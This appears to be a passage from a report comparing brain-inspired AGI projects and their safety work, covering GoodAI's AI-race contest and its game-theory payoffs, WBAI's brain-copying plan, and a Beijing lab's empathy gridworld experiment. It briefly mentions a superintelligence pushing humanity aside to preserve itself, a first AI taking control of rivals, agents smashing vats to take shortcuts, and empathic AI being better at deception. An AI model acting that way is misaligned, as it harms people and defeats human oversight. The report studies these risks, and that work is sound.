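The safety arm of a brain-inspired programme has thus spent most of its time on transformers, the design that Astera's engineers hope to surpass. This makes sense because today's powerful AI systems are transformers, and anyone can download one and record all of its activity. The research will also keep its value if Astera's brain-inspired approach fails. Other funders evidently find it useful for current AI. Astera and Coefficient Giving funded the study by Balcells and colleagues, as did the UK AI Security Institute through a grant that OpenAI paid for.

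If the wager succeeds, Simplex's findings will have to apply to a different kind of machine. The best evidence that they might comes from recurrent networks, which take in one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, as a brain must. In a demonstration on Simplex's website, a recurrent network with only 42 parameters learns Mess3 in the visitor's browser and forms the fractal. The quantum-style geometries also appeared in four architectures, three of them recurrent. Recurrent networks also tended to represent the five processes in separate parts, but this separation became less clear as the networks got bigger.

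Simplex wants a theory that also applies to biological intelligence, but so far this is only a hope. Astera says the team is "beginning to bridge insights to neuroscience". Shai told Mahalingam that neuroscientists have had to choose between human brains, which they can barely access, and rats, which are easier to record from but do less interesting things. Artificial networks let researchers develop a theory on a system they can observe completely. In their 2025 paper, Riechers and colleagues call the extension to biological networks a "tantalizing possibility" but say they did not investigate it.

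In an experiment much like Shai's old job, researchers could expose an animal to a sequence generated by a known hidden process, record from its neurons, and test whether their activity traces out the predicted shape. This would be harder than the same test on a transformer, not least because they would have to motivate the animal to predict the sequence. Astera is well placed to try it, since Tsao's division plans to record from very large numbers of neurons at once. A positive result would give Simplex and the neuroscientists a common way to describe what a brain and a machine represent.

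## GoodAI: general AI research and a prize contest on the AI race

GoodAI, a Prague company that was itself developing AI, held a contest in 2018 for ideas on how to keep AI developers from neglecting safety in a race to be first. It gave out $15,000 in prizes, much less than Astera spends supporting its safety researchers for years at a time.

GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa, made his money from video games, mainly Space Engineers, which had sold more than two million copies by 2017. He started the company in January 2014, and it grew to about 20 researchers. He says in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) that he invested $10 million in GoodAI. Like McCaleb at Astera, Rosa paid for the research and led it. He wrote in Singularity Weblog's *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge is a Path to Human-level AI* that GoodAI's mission was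 to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

### Teaching an AI like a child

In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treat intelligence as a way of searching for solutions to problems, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. They give the example of a newborn who has to get to the airport. She would almost never get there by trying actions at random, because there are too many to try. Once she has learned to crawl, walk and open doors, the remaining problem is much smaller.

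GoodAI wanted to train an AI in the same way. Rosa and Feyereisl call learning "gradual" when each skill builds on earlier ones, and "guided" when a teacher decides what the learner should try next. The lessons would take place in a "School for AI", a simulated world with simplified physics and a simple language.

Programmers would first build in a few very general abilities, such as reusing old skills and rudimentary self-improvement. The AI would then copy its teacher, with an error signal to correct it. Once it understood language, the teacher could instruct it in words, and it would explore more on its own. Eventually it would match most people at most tasks and keep improving itself.

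The brain plays only a small part in this plan, which is modeled more on childhood. Rosa and Feyereisl mention animal brains as one source of shortcuts, alongside evolution and other systems, and they take the order of the lessons from Jean Piaget's work on how children develop.

GoodAI's later design, Badger, has a closer connection. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent made of many small units called experts. All experts follow the same rule, or policy, for exchanging messages and updating memory, but each has its own memory. Training has two loops. In the outer loop, the developers test generations of agents on many tasks and adjust the shared policy to favour agents that adapt quickly. In the inner loop, the policy is frozen, and an agent facing a new task can learn only through the messages its experts exchange and the resulting changes to their memories.

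This arrangement should make the agent easy to enlarge, since adding an expert only means copying an existing one. But if all the experts start with the same memory and receive the same input, they behave identically, so GoodAI tried giving them different starting memories or different inputs.

Rosa and colleagues compare the experts to neurons, which also follow common rules and communicate with one another. Badger would not work without that principle, so the label "brain-inspired" means something here. But they also draw the principle from human societies, in which individuals train as specialists. The shared policy can be a neural network or a hand-written program, so it need not resemble anything a neuron does. Badger is brain-inspired in a much weaker sense than the AGI Byrnes describes.

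### What guided learning was supposed to prevent

Rosa and Feyereisl claim one safety advantage for their method. An AI given a goal will probably try the skills it already has before inventing new behavior, so it should be less likely to find a harmful strategy than a system trained on a single objective. Similarly, a child who wants to reach the airport will walk and open doors rather than try to learn to fly.

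This is plausible for a weak learner, and Byrnes thinks a similar effect keeps today's coding assistants from behaving badly. But familiar skills can also combine into a harmful plan, just as a child who can walk and open doors can leave the house.

Rosa and Feyereisl also list this effect as a drawback of their method. A child who always walks will never discover that flying might be a better way to travel. A developer who wants the best performance therefore has a reason to weaken the habit. GoodAI's plan does this by having the AI explore more as its skills grow, so the protection would be strongest when the AI was least capable. They also concede that they cannot guarantee an AI would keep behaving as expected once its teacher stopped providing rewards.

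Badger similarly leaves open what goals a powerful agent should have. Its outer loop rewards quick adaptation, and the feedback in its inner loop can be almost anything that helps the agent adapt, including a reward or a set of correct answers.

GoodAI put off that decision early on. In a preview of GoodAI's research roadmap, Rosa (2015) left "goal alignment (safety, ethics)" to future versions, along with language, creativity and several other abilities. In its 2016 framework, GoodAI promised a separate "futuristic roadmap" of the dangers it expected and how it would reduce them, and presented this as a commitment to openness. In an article for Singularity Weblog that November, Rosa (2016) named recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself, as one of GoodAI's main building principles. He also listed the ability to postpone or stop such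 a process once it had begun.

In August 2017 GoodAI joined 116 other AI firms in supporting a ban on "killer robots". Together these statements committed the company to explaining its plans in public and opposing one kind of weapon, but not to slowing down its own research.

### A first round without a winner

GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge in February 2017 and set aside $5 million for prizes over several years. Rosa called it citizen science because anybody could enter.

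The opening round tested gradual learning. Contestants wrote agents that exchanged bytes with a program, which set them tasks and gave feedback. GoodAI's *Round results* says the aim was to find agents that learned new tasks efficiently, so an agent got no credit for being very good at tasks it already knew. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but GoodAI received only 13 submissions by the end of the round in August. No agent solved all the tasks in the final test, and the jury declared no winner.

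The jury still wanted to reward the effort, so it split a $7,000 second prize for the best idea among four finalists. They included Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut, and Andrés del Campo Novales, a Microsoft engineer who had spent more than 150 hours of evenings and weekends on his entry. Rosa and Feyereisl had imagined a prize of millions of dollars for an agent that could learn gradually. Gradual learning is close to the continual learning that Obelisk has studied for years, and it was probably too hard a problem for people working in their spare time.

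### Why the next round was about the race

The question for the second round came from the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI founded to compare different groups' plans for reaching human-level AI. GoodAI called the institute independent, although Jan Feyereisl worked for both. On 29 May 2017 the institute held a workshop at GoodAI's office with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

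Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) write in *Avoiding the Precipice* that they were brought together by the worry that whoever builds AGI first may gain a lead nobody else can close. A developer who believes this will be tempted to skip safety work, because it is slow, and may also break agreements with other developers. The group drew charts of how a race might develop and concluded that cooperation should start with matters that demanded little of each company, so that trust could grow. They also proposed a kind of "AI safety helpline", which developers could consult anonymously without revealing what they were building.

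In *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) added the harder questions of what would make the winner of a race keep its earlier promises, and how anyone could guarantee safety if some developers refused to cooperate and nobody knew who they were.

Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report that participants at a second workshop, in Tokyo that October, doubted whether avoiding the race was possible or even desirable, since competition can bring out better ideas. They preferred to guide the race, and GoodAI dropped "avoidance" from the contest's title. Participants thought a good outcome would be one in which coming second was acceptable. They suggested that developers write the rules as if they did not know who would win, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance".

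Rosa and his co-authors also warned that alarm in the media could lead to excessive regulation. This view suited a company trying to build AGI quickly, although participants made a fair argument that rules developers find unbearable may drive them to work in secret. GoodAI had already joined the race it was asking how to manage, and would have least welcomed proposals that it stop.

### The contest and its judges

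The second round, Solving the AI Race, ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. GoodAI asked entrants how to prevent developers from ignoring safety procedures or agreements in order to deploy AI sooner, and how to prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of AI for itself. Entrants could submit policies, analyses, forecasts or better ways of thinking about the problem, with a summary of no more than two pages. GoodAI reserved the right to publish submissions. According to Singularity Weblog, the round's advisory board included people from Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent.

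The contest attracted 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. GoodAI's staff read them all and gave the judges an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names the five judges:

- Danit Gal, a technology researcher at Keio University;
- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville;
- Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology;
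- Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai;
- Rosa himself.

Each judge gave every shortlisted entry between 0 and 3 points on five criteria: impact (how much the idea could improve humanity's chances of a good future), feasibility (how practical it was), acceptance (how likely the people involved were to agree to it), integrity (which included fairness to everyone affected), and novelty. The judges scored independently, then met to add up the points.

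GoodAI originally planned to have industry leaders judge the ten best entries separately and award their own prize. The acceptance criterion partly served that purpose instead. It helped exclude schemes that no company would adopt, but it also penalised any proposal that would place a real burden on developers. An enforceable ban might score 3 for impact and 0 for acceptance, and lose to a milder idea that scored 2 for each.

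### The six winning entries

Three entries received $3,000 each and three received $2,000. Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer, won one of the $3,000 prizes for *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race: Mitigating the problems associated with the AI Race*. He was the only winner whose biography described him as building AGI. He planned a biologically inspired system with provisions for emotion and creative thought, and he wanted people to be able to inspect it. He believed that anyone attempting AGI should begin with neuroscience and that deep learning would not produce it.

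In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call a solution local if it makes one AI safe but leaves other developers free to build dangerous ones. A global solution must cover every AI on Earth, and they sort the candidates into four kinds.

One option is to have no advanced AI, through a ban or by restricting something developers need. Chips are an obvious target because Turchin and Denkenberger counted about 200 chip factories in the world, but they expected that enough computers already existed to build a dangerous AI. An international agency strong enough to enforce a ban would amount to a world government, and they thought only a spectacular accident could win support for it.

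Another option is to let the first powerful AI prevent the creation of others. It could do this peacefully, through commercial success or extraordinary negotiating skill, or by military takeover. The authors warn that the idea gives governments a motive to turn AI into a weapon. They are more hopeful about a single large project that gathers the best researchers, because a lead of several years would give it time to work on safety.

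The remaining possibilities are a network of many AIs that police one another, and people who enhance themselves with AI or become part of it. The classification is useful mainly for checking whether a proposed method for aligning AI comes with an explanation of how every other developer will come to use it.

The third $3,000 prize went to Ehrik Aldana, a recent Yale graduate, for an essay on whether two countries would cooperate on AI safety. Aldana (2018) argues in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* that the answer depends on how each side values the possible outcomes. If both would rather cooperate than race, but each would gain most by cheating, they face the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the worst outcome for each side is that both race, while in Deadlock both prefer a race to an agreement. The Stag Hunt is the most promising case, because both sides prefer mutual cooperation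 to any other outcome. Aldana advises governments to find out which game they are playing before choosing a strategy.

*Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, a runner-up by Gordon Worley, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AGI developers, a body through which an industry makes and enforces its own rules, as bar associations do for lawyers. Worley hoped it could change developers' incentives so that they favoured safety over speed.

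David Klimek, a business consultant, submitted a framework for managing the risks of AI. Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter and novelist, and Anastasia Slabukho, one of his writing students, proposed an AI Engineers' Guild. The guild would organise the people who build AI, whereas Worley's proposal would organise the groups they work for.

### Why a developer cuts safety

Aldana's essay includes numerical examples of an AI race. He had the United States and China in mind, but the arithmetic also works for two companies. Each developer either keeps to an agreement with strict safety standards or develops AI outside it with fewer precautions. In his prisoner's dilemma example, the results for one developer, A, are as follows.

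| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| **A breaks it** | 7.6 | 2.4 |

A does better by breaking the agreement whatever the rival does. It gets 7.6 instead of 3.2 if the rival keeps the agreement, and 2.4 instead of 1.2 if the rival breaks it. The rival ranks its own outcomes the same way, so both cut safety, although neither developer wanted a disaster. A ends up with 2.4, when it could have had 3.2 if both had kept the agreement.

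Aldana's formulas produce these numbers if A values a beneficial AI at 10 and counts a harmful one as a loss of 4. Suppose A thinks a joint project under the agreement would have an 80 per cent chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 20 per cent chance of producing a harmful one, and that A would receive half the benefit. Its stake in the joint project is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

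Working alone, with fewer precautions, A expects a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of harm, but it would not have to share. Its solo project is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4

A also expects a rival working alone to have a 50 per cent chance of producing a harmful AI, which lowers A's payoff by 0.5 × 4 = 2. All the payoffs in the table come from these three amounts. A developer that cheats on a loyal partner gets the value of both projects, 3.2 + 4.4 = 7.6. A loyal developer whose partner cheats gets 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. If both cheat, there is no joint project and A gets 4.4 − 2 = 2.4.

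A therefore gains by cheating on a loyal rival whenever A's solo project is worth more than zero, and on a disloyal rival whenever the solo project is worth more than A's stake in the joint one. The damage the rival might do doesn't affect A's choice, since A suffers it either way. A also ignores the damage its own carelessness might do to the rival. Sensible people can race towards something they all fear because each developer takes risks whose harm falls partly on others.

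The model overstates the payoff from cheating, because cheats keep their full share of the joint project, when a partner who discovered the cheating would probably expel them. But the model is too optimistic about safety when both sides race. Aldana expects safety to be worst in that case, yet his examples use the same chance of harm whether one side races or both do.

### What each proposal would change

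Aldana mainly suggests convincing the public and political leaders that AI could be catastrophic. In the example, this raises the loss from a harmful AI, which would have to go from 4 to more than 15 before A's solo project became worthless and A had nothing to gain from cheating. Warnings would have to make A see the danger as far greater, and A would have to believe them while its own engineers were saying that success was close.

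A self-regulatory organisation like Worley's could work by punishing developers that break the rules. A penalty of 2 would reduce the value of A's solo project to 2.4, below its stake of 3.2 in the joint one. A would then keep the agreement if it expected the rival to cheat, but would still cheat on a rival that kept it. To prevent that as well, the penalty would have to exceed 4.4, or 8.8 if the organisation caught only half the cheats. A voluntary body might struggle to impose such a penalty on its largest members, because they could leave.

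An engineers' guild whose members refused to work on unsafe systems would affect the solo project too. If the refusals halved A's chance of producing any AI by itself, whether beneficial or harmful, the solo project would be worth 2.2. Restricting chips would have much the same effect, since a developer without enough computers would be less likely to finish. Neither measure removes the temptation completely unless it stops the solo project.

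A risk-management framework like Klimek's would help most if developers were underestimating their own chance of causing harm. If A found that this chance was 60 per cent instead of 40, and its chance of success correspondingly lower, its solo project would be worth only 1.6. No penalty would be needed, but A would have to accept an unwelcome estimate.

Developers could also divide the benefits differently, which GoodAI's second question was partly about. This does not work well in the example, because A would need more than 65 per cent of the joint project's benefits for its stake to be worth more than going alone, and so would a rival in the same position.

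Some attractive proposals would make cheating more tempting. If the first AI could take control of all the others, as in one of Turchin and Denkenberger's categories, coming first would be worth more than 10. Safety tools that anyone can use would also do this. If they raised A's chance of succeeding alone from 60 to 80 per cent and halved its chance of causing harm, the solo project would be worth 7.2. A would be more likely to leave the agreement but much less likely to cause a disaster by leaving, so it would be a mistake to judge the tools by whether developers cooperate.

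The model also shows a weakness in Aldana's treatment of the Stag Hunt. He says that both sides should cooperate whatever the other does, but under his own ranking of the outcomes, a player who expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. Two governments that both want an agreement could still race because neither trusts the other, so they would need ways to verify each other's conduct as well as a shared fear of AI.

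Aldana acknowledges that nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and that a third country or repeated dealings could change the result. The basic conclusion has held up in later work by RAND, the American policy research organisation, which modelled the decision to speed up AGI development and found that incentives will favour acceleration until somebody designs mechanisms for coordination.

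### What came of the ideas

The judges decided that no entry offered a complete and robust solution. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) said that the round was only a first stage, meant to collect as many different ideas as possible. He expected the next round to set concrete performance targets and test whether the solutions were robust.

In August 2018 five of the prizewinners came to Prague for the Human-Level AI Conference, which GoodAI helped to organise. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists the people who joined them for a session on the race, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA. The session gave Stuttard, Slabukho and Athimoolam, a freelancer, access that $2,000 or $3,000 could not have bought. Earlier that summer, GoodAI had discussed the race with officials and companies at a Berlin workshop it organised with the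 Aspen Institute Germany and the Estonian Embassy. GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018) describes the workshop.

The promised round with measurable targets does not seem to have taken place. Rosa had also said that the gradual learning contest would continue in 2018. But GoodAI's *AI Challenge*, a later summary, describes the whole Challenge as two rounds, Gradual Learning and Solving the AI Race. The two rounds' cash prizes totalled $22,000, less than 0.5% of the $5 million fund.

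Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Turchin and Denkenberger developed their classification with a third author and published it there as *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). The publisher later reprinted the special issue as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*. Worley posted his proposal as a preprint in October 2018.

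Aldana's essay appeared in the *Yale Review of International Studies*. GoodAI deserves less credit for this essay, because he had become interested in the subject in a seminar taught by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. The prize brought attention to research that Yale had already supported.

Any effect on GoodAI is harder to find. In September 2018 GoodAI published *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, which describes three scenarios for a hypothetical company that builds AGI first. In one, the company fears its competitors, releases the AGI before testing it properly and loses control. In another, developers take safety seriously and either form a global alliance or work in secret. The third is a slow transition from specialised AI, during which companies learn to trust one another.

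GoodAI concluded that a safety consortium would help and that finding the right incentives to cooperate remained one of the biggest challenges. It had started from roughly the same position, having drawn a similar chart with the same imaginary company before the Prague workshop of May 2017. The new article links to the six winning entries and mentions the kinds of proposals in them, but does not use any of them to solve the incentive problem.

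GoodAI's research roadmap for 2021 and 2022 gave the company's goal as building "safe general AI – as fast as possible". Rosa's earlier version of the mission statement did not include the word "safe". According to GoodAI, the system it hoped to build would keep adapting and would invent its own goals. Adding "safe" was welcome, but since GoodAI has studied why speed undermines safety, it might have been expected to reconsider "as fast as possible" as well.

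Since then Rosa's interests have moved towards products. On his blog he now lists his main projects as Space Engineers 2, a game engine called VRAGE3, a game called AI People, and autonomous agents. These agents could control characters in his games or, as he puts it, "swarms of autonomous and intelligent drones". Autonomous drones are close to the technology GoodAI warned about in 2017, though drones also have many peaceful uses, and Rosa describes his long-term aim as making civilization stronger and more resilient. It would be useful to know how the company applies its support for a ban on killer robots to this work.

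### Contest or staff?

GoodAI's contest reached a wide range of people. The entrants included a screenwriter and his student, whom a safety team would probably never have interviewed, and a freelancer who rejected deep learning, whom an established laboratory might have overlooked. Anonymous judging gave them the same chance as Turchin, who had been writing about global risks for a decade. The entries' approaches to the race ranged from game theory to professional guilds, and a small team with a common training might have missed some of them.

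The contest was also very cheap. The prizes came to about $254 for each of the 59 submissions, and the full $15,000 would pay a senior Simplex researcher for one month at the bottom of Astera's advertised range. These figures understate the contest's full cost, since GoodAI also paid for workshops and its staff read every entry. Contestants did much of the work without pay, and 53 of the 59 entries earned nothing.

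The contest's main weakness was that the judges found gaps in every proposal, but GoodAI had not arranged to pay anyone to fill them. Turchin and Denkenberger continued their work anyway. At Astera, by contrast, Byrnes has been able to spend years on one question. A contest rewards the best answer available on the closing date, so it suits a question that somebody has nearly solved but is a poor way to fund research that may take ten years.

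Contestants also could not see GoodAI's unfinished designs. They wrote about the incentives of all AI developers, and even an excellent entry would not have helped Badger's engineers decide what feedback to give their agents. The subject was reasonable, because outsiders can study competition without access to anyone's code. But GoodAI was therefore paying for governance research, and it meets the stricter test for hosting alignment research only if work on the AI race counts as alignment research.

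GoodAI could have combined the two methods by using the contest to find promising people and then hiring a few of them. It had set aside enough money to do this, since $5 million would pay one researcher $180,000 a year for more than 27 years.

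## Other brain-inspired projects that do safety research

For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) looked for every project trying to build AGI and found 72. They rated 18 of these, a quarter, as active on safety, meaning that the project had a dedicated effort. Another 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. They could not identify a position for the other 38.

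Some of the 18 ratings are generous. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that dates from 1984, qualified because people can review its reasoning. Susaro, a small company, qualified because it promised an unprecedented degree of safety on its website, although its founder had called AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent". Leabra, Randall O'Reilly's model of the brain, qualified because of the 2017 paper on neuromorphic AGI. GoodAI had a better case because it had its contest and reported having a safety team, led by Marek Havrda.

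Fitzgerald and colleagues may also have missed some projects and safety work, because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. Obelisk, which Astera founded that year, is not on their list.

Most of the 18 projects fail the stricter test, which requires a brain-based design, paid alignment researchers and published results. Apart from Astera and GoodAI, the closest to passing are a Japanese nonprofit, a laboratory in Beijing, and DeepMind in its early years.

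### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Tokyo nonprofit that promotes AGI modelled on the entire human brain. WBAI states in *The Future of AI* that it aims to complete a human-like AGI by 2030. It is small for such a goal. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues placed it in a size class of roughly 5 to 15 full-time staff and reported support from companies including Toyota and Panasonic.

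Its chair, Yamakawa, writes in *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) that very few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to write a brain-like program. He therefore divides the work between people who know the neuroscience, who draw up a "brain reference architecture", and programmers, who use it as a specification.

One part of this architecture is a map of which groups of neurons send signals to which. Its smallest unit is a cluster of neurons of the same type in the same region, so the map leaves out the chemistry inside each cell. The other part is a diagram of what each piece of the circuit might compute, drawn in the format software engineers use for the components of a program. Neuroscientists understand how only a few regions work, so for the rest the designers have to propose a function that fits the wiring.

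Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia. In a common type of reinforcement learning, one component estimates the value of each possible action, while another calculates the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. He matches the first component to part of the striatum and the second to a group of cells that release dopamine. The dopamine pathway on the map becomes the error signal in the diagram. A programmer could then write this part of the system without knowing any anatomy.

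A plan to copy the whole brain has a safety advantage because it must eventually include the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the inborn drives. Obelisk's engineers, by contrast, can study the neocortex and leave motives until later. If WBAI finishes its architecture, someone will have to diagram these drives and will largely determine the AGI's motives by doing so.

So far, though, there is little sign that safety determined the design. Yamakawa argues that copying the brain would be faster, because developers could combine machine learning components in far too many ways to try them all, and the brain is a combination known to work. WBAI's website, which Fitzgerald and colleagues quote, also calls a human-like form "a relatively safe choice" for the first AGI. Both arguments may be right, but WBAI would have chosen the same design for speed alone, so the safety argument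 doesn't show that concern about safety changed the design.

Yamakawa himself is the safety researcher at WBAI. He is also a director of the AI Alignment Network, a separate organisation, and a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo. A University of Tokyo publication list includes a talk he gave on the whole-brain approach at the Japan AI Alignment Conference. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) cites Yamakawa's 2019 paper on the conditions for peace in a society of AIs. The 2019 paper appeared in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, which also published Turchin and Denkenberger's work from GoodAI's contest.

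According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa believes that superintelligence has become unavoidable because AI now helps to develop AI, and that people will find it difficult to control. It might push humanity aside to preserve itself, which he calls betrayal. He thinks the most promising response is mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, in which friendly AIs help keep human society stable.

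In nature, mutualism lasts because each species supplies something the other needs, as when flowers feed the bees that pollinate them. People would gain a lot from a friendly superintelligence, but it is hard to say what it would need from them. If it needed nothing, it would have to value people for their own sake, so its designers would still have to work out how to give it the right motives.

WBAI only narrowly passes the stricter test, because Yamakawa's alignment post is with another organisation. He leads both the building and the safety research, so the builders cannot easily ignore the safety researcher, whereas at Astera they can, but nobody has the job of telling him when he is wrong.

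In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), an interview with Yamakawa, WBAI describes its mission as open development, so that human-friendly AGI becomes "a public good for all of mankind". Openness would let outsiders examine the diagram for the drives and object to it, but would also let a careless developer use the rest of the architecture without it.

### Empathy experiments in Beijing

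The strongest candidate outside Astera is Yi Zeng's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *BrainCog* (2022) describes the laboratory's software platform, which uses spiking neural networks. The units in these networks communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The platform includes models of decision-making, causal reasoning and social cognition, and its model of movement has parts corresponding to the basal ganglia and cerebellum.

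The builders and the safety researchers are largely the same people. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's alignment programme, and six of its sixteen authors belong to both the brain-inspired laboratory and a Beijing safety institute. This is a recent development, as Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify any position on safety at the academy's Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence in 2020. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) announced a spiking network from Zeng's team meant to help other agents avoid danger.

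The group's most informative experiment is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on a 7-by-5 grid containing a goal, some vats and, in most layouts, a person trapped in a vat. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It could smash adjacent vats, but if it walked into one, it was stuck until the episode ended.

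These points did not depend on what happened to the vats or the people. The researchers wanted the agent to rescue anyone who was trapped, leave the other vats alone, and then reach the goal, so they added two terms to the reward.

Both terms use a set of reward rules that the computer makes up at random. As the agent explores, it learns how well it could do under each rule. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be its estimate for rule *i* if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The empathy term applies the same estimates to the other person's situation, s′:

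empathy = average over *i* of [Qᵢ(s′, a) − Qᵢ(s′, ∅)]

This is positive if the action leaves the other person better off than inaction would. The damage term uses the agent's own situation and counts only losses:

damage = average over *i* of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

The total reward is the task reward, minus α times the damage, plus β times the empathy, all divided by the average of α and β. The weights α and β set how much damage and empathy affect the total reward.

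Random rules can teach an agent something about kindness because, whatever a rule rewards, someone who can move around has a better chance of getting it than someone stuck in a vat. The agent has been stuck in vats itself, so it has learned that they are bad places to be under almost any rule.

Tong and colleagues tested the terms separately and together, with these results over the last 100 training episodes:

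| | Task reward only | Plus damage | Plus empathy | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vats left intact, nobody trapped** | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| **People rescued, vat off the direct route** | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| **People rescued, detour needed to spare an empty vat** | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

An agent with only the damage term let people stay trapped, and one with only the empathy term smashed empty vats to save time. An agent with both terms usually did what the researchers wanted.

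In another layout, the person's vat stood directly between the agent and the goal. The agent with only the task reward rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time because it was taking the shortest path. Anyone who saw only that layout would have thought the agent kind. This is a small example of Byrnes's warning that good behavior in training proves little about motives.

The full method was not completely reliable. In a C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, Tong and colleagues show a path that goes around the vats, but the agent broke a third of them on average. When α and β were both 1, the penalty was too weak, and the agent sometimes smashed vats to take a shortcut.

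This experiment is a small attempt to supply the reward function that Byrnes leaves unspecified, but it skips the part he finds hardest. The agent does not have to learn to recognise people, because its input includes a layer that marks where the other person is. The empathy term also measures what a person is able to do and ignores what the person wants, so the agent would smash the vat even if someone had climbed in by choice.

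The trapped person also never takes advantage of the agent's help, though real people might. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with agents that give gifts to others but adjust their generosity to the relationship, so that they are harder to exploit.

The safety work changed the agent's reward but not its network. Tong and colleagues used an ordinary network for their main tests, then replaced its units with spiking ones and found that the method still worked. So the method is useful to other developers, but the experiment is not evidence that brain-like AI is safer. The damage term builds on earlier safety research by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and others, who were not trying to copy the brain.

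Even so, the laboratory has brought safety research closer to its builders than Astera appears to have. The code for the vat experiment is public and included in the BrainCog platform, among its social cognition examples, where anyone building with the platform can find it.

Zeng and colleagues have much larger ambitions for empathy, and cite the vat experiment and *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) as early steps. They think that training an AI on human approval produces only superficial alignment. In their view, an AI should first acquire a sense of self, then learn to understand other minds, and then come to care about others' interests as its own. They base this on the evolution of morality, which they trace to mammals' care for their young. They think developers should begin while AI is weak enough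 to control, much as parents teach a small child.

This resembles the upbringing that Jilk, Herd and colleagues proposed in 2017. Herd later objected that social instincts have not kept people from genocide, and that objection applies here too. Zeng and colleagues recognise that an AI that understands other minds will also be better at deceiving them, so they would keep fixed limits and human oversight as well.

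Zeng and colleagues' most unusual proposal is that people should change as well as AI. They expect AGI to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want humans and AI to work out shared values together. It would then be hard to tell whether the AI had become aligned with people or had persuaded them to agree with it. They say humans should make the ultimate decisions, but they also see no reason for a superintelligence to keep to conventional human values. They do not explain how people could make sure that their decisions were followed.

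### Does early DeepMind count?

DeepMind is the strongest evidence against the claim that few organisations combine brain-inspired AGI with safety research. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist. Fitzgerald and colleagues list DeepMind among the four largest AGI projects of 2020 and rate it as active on safety because of its research with OpenAI.

The best-known result of that collaboration, from 2017, concerns the question that Byrnes says reinforcement learning specialists neglect. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the one they preferred, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. No other safety research in this comparison has so obviously affected what developers do, although most of those developers were working on language models.

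DeepMind could also name principles its systems shared with the brain. Its Atari-playing program stored past experiences and replayed them during training, and it played much worse without this replay. Its designers compared the method to replay in the hippocampus. DeepMind also built MuZero, which Byrnes gives as an example of the type of algorithm he expects.

Yamakawa, however, writes that DeepMind built mainly on deep learning and reinforcement learning and referred to the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction. Some of the resemblance to the brain was also found after the fact, when neuroscientists noticed that dopamine cells behave much like the error signal programmers were already using in reinforcement learning.

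Google DeepMind reasonably belongs on the list for several years from about 2017, when it was building agents that borrowed from neuroscience while its safety researchers published work on reward functions. Its main models are now transformers, so today it fails the test for the same reason as Anthropic and OpenAI. This change is also relevant to Astera, because DeepMind's safety researchers had to move to the new design along with the company.

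### Projects that fall short

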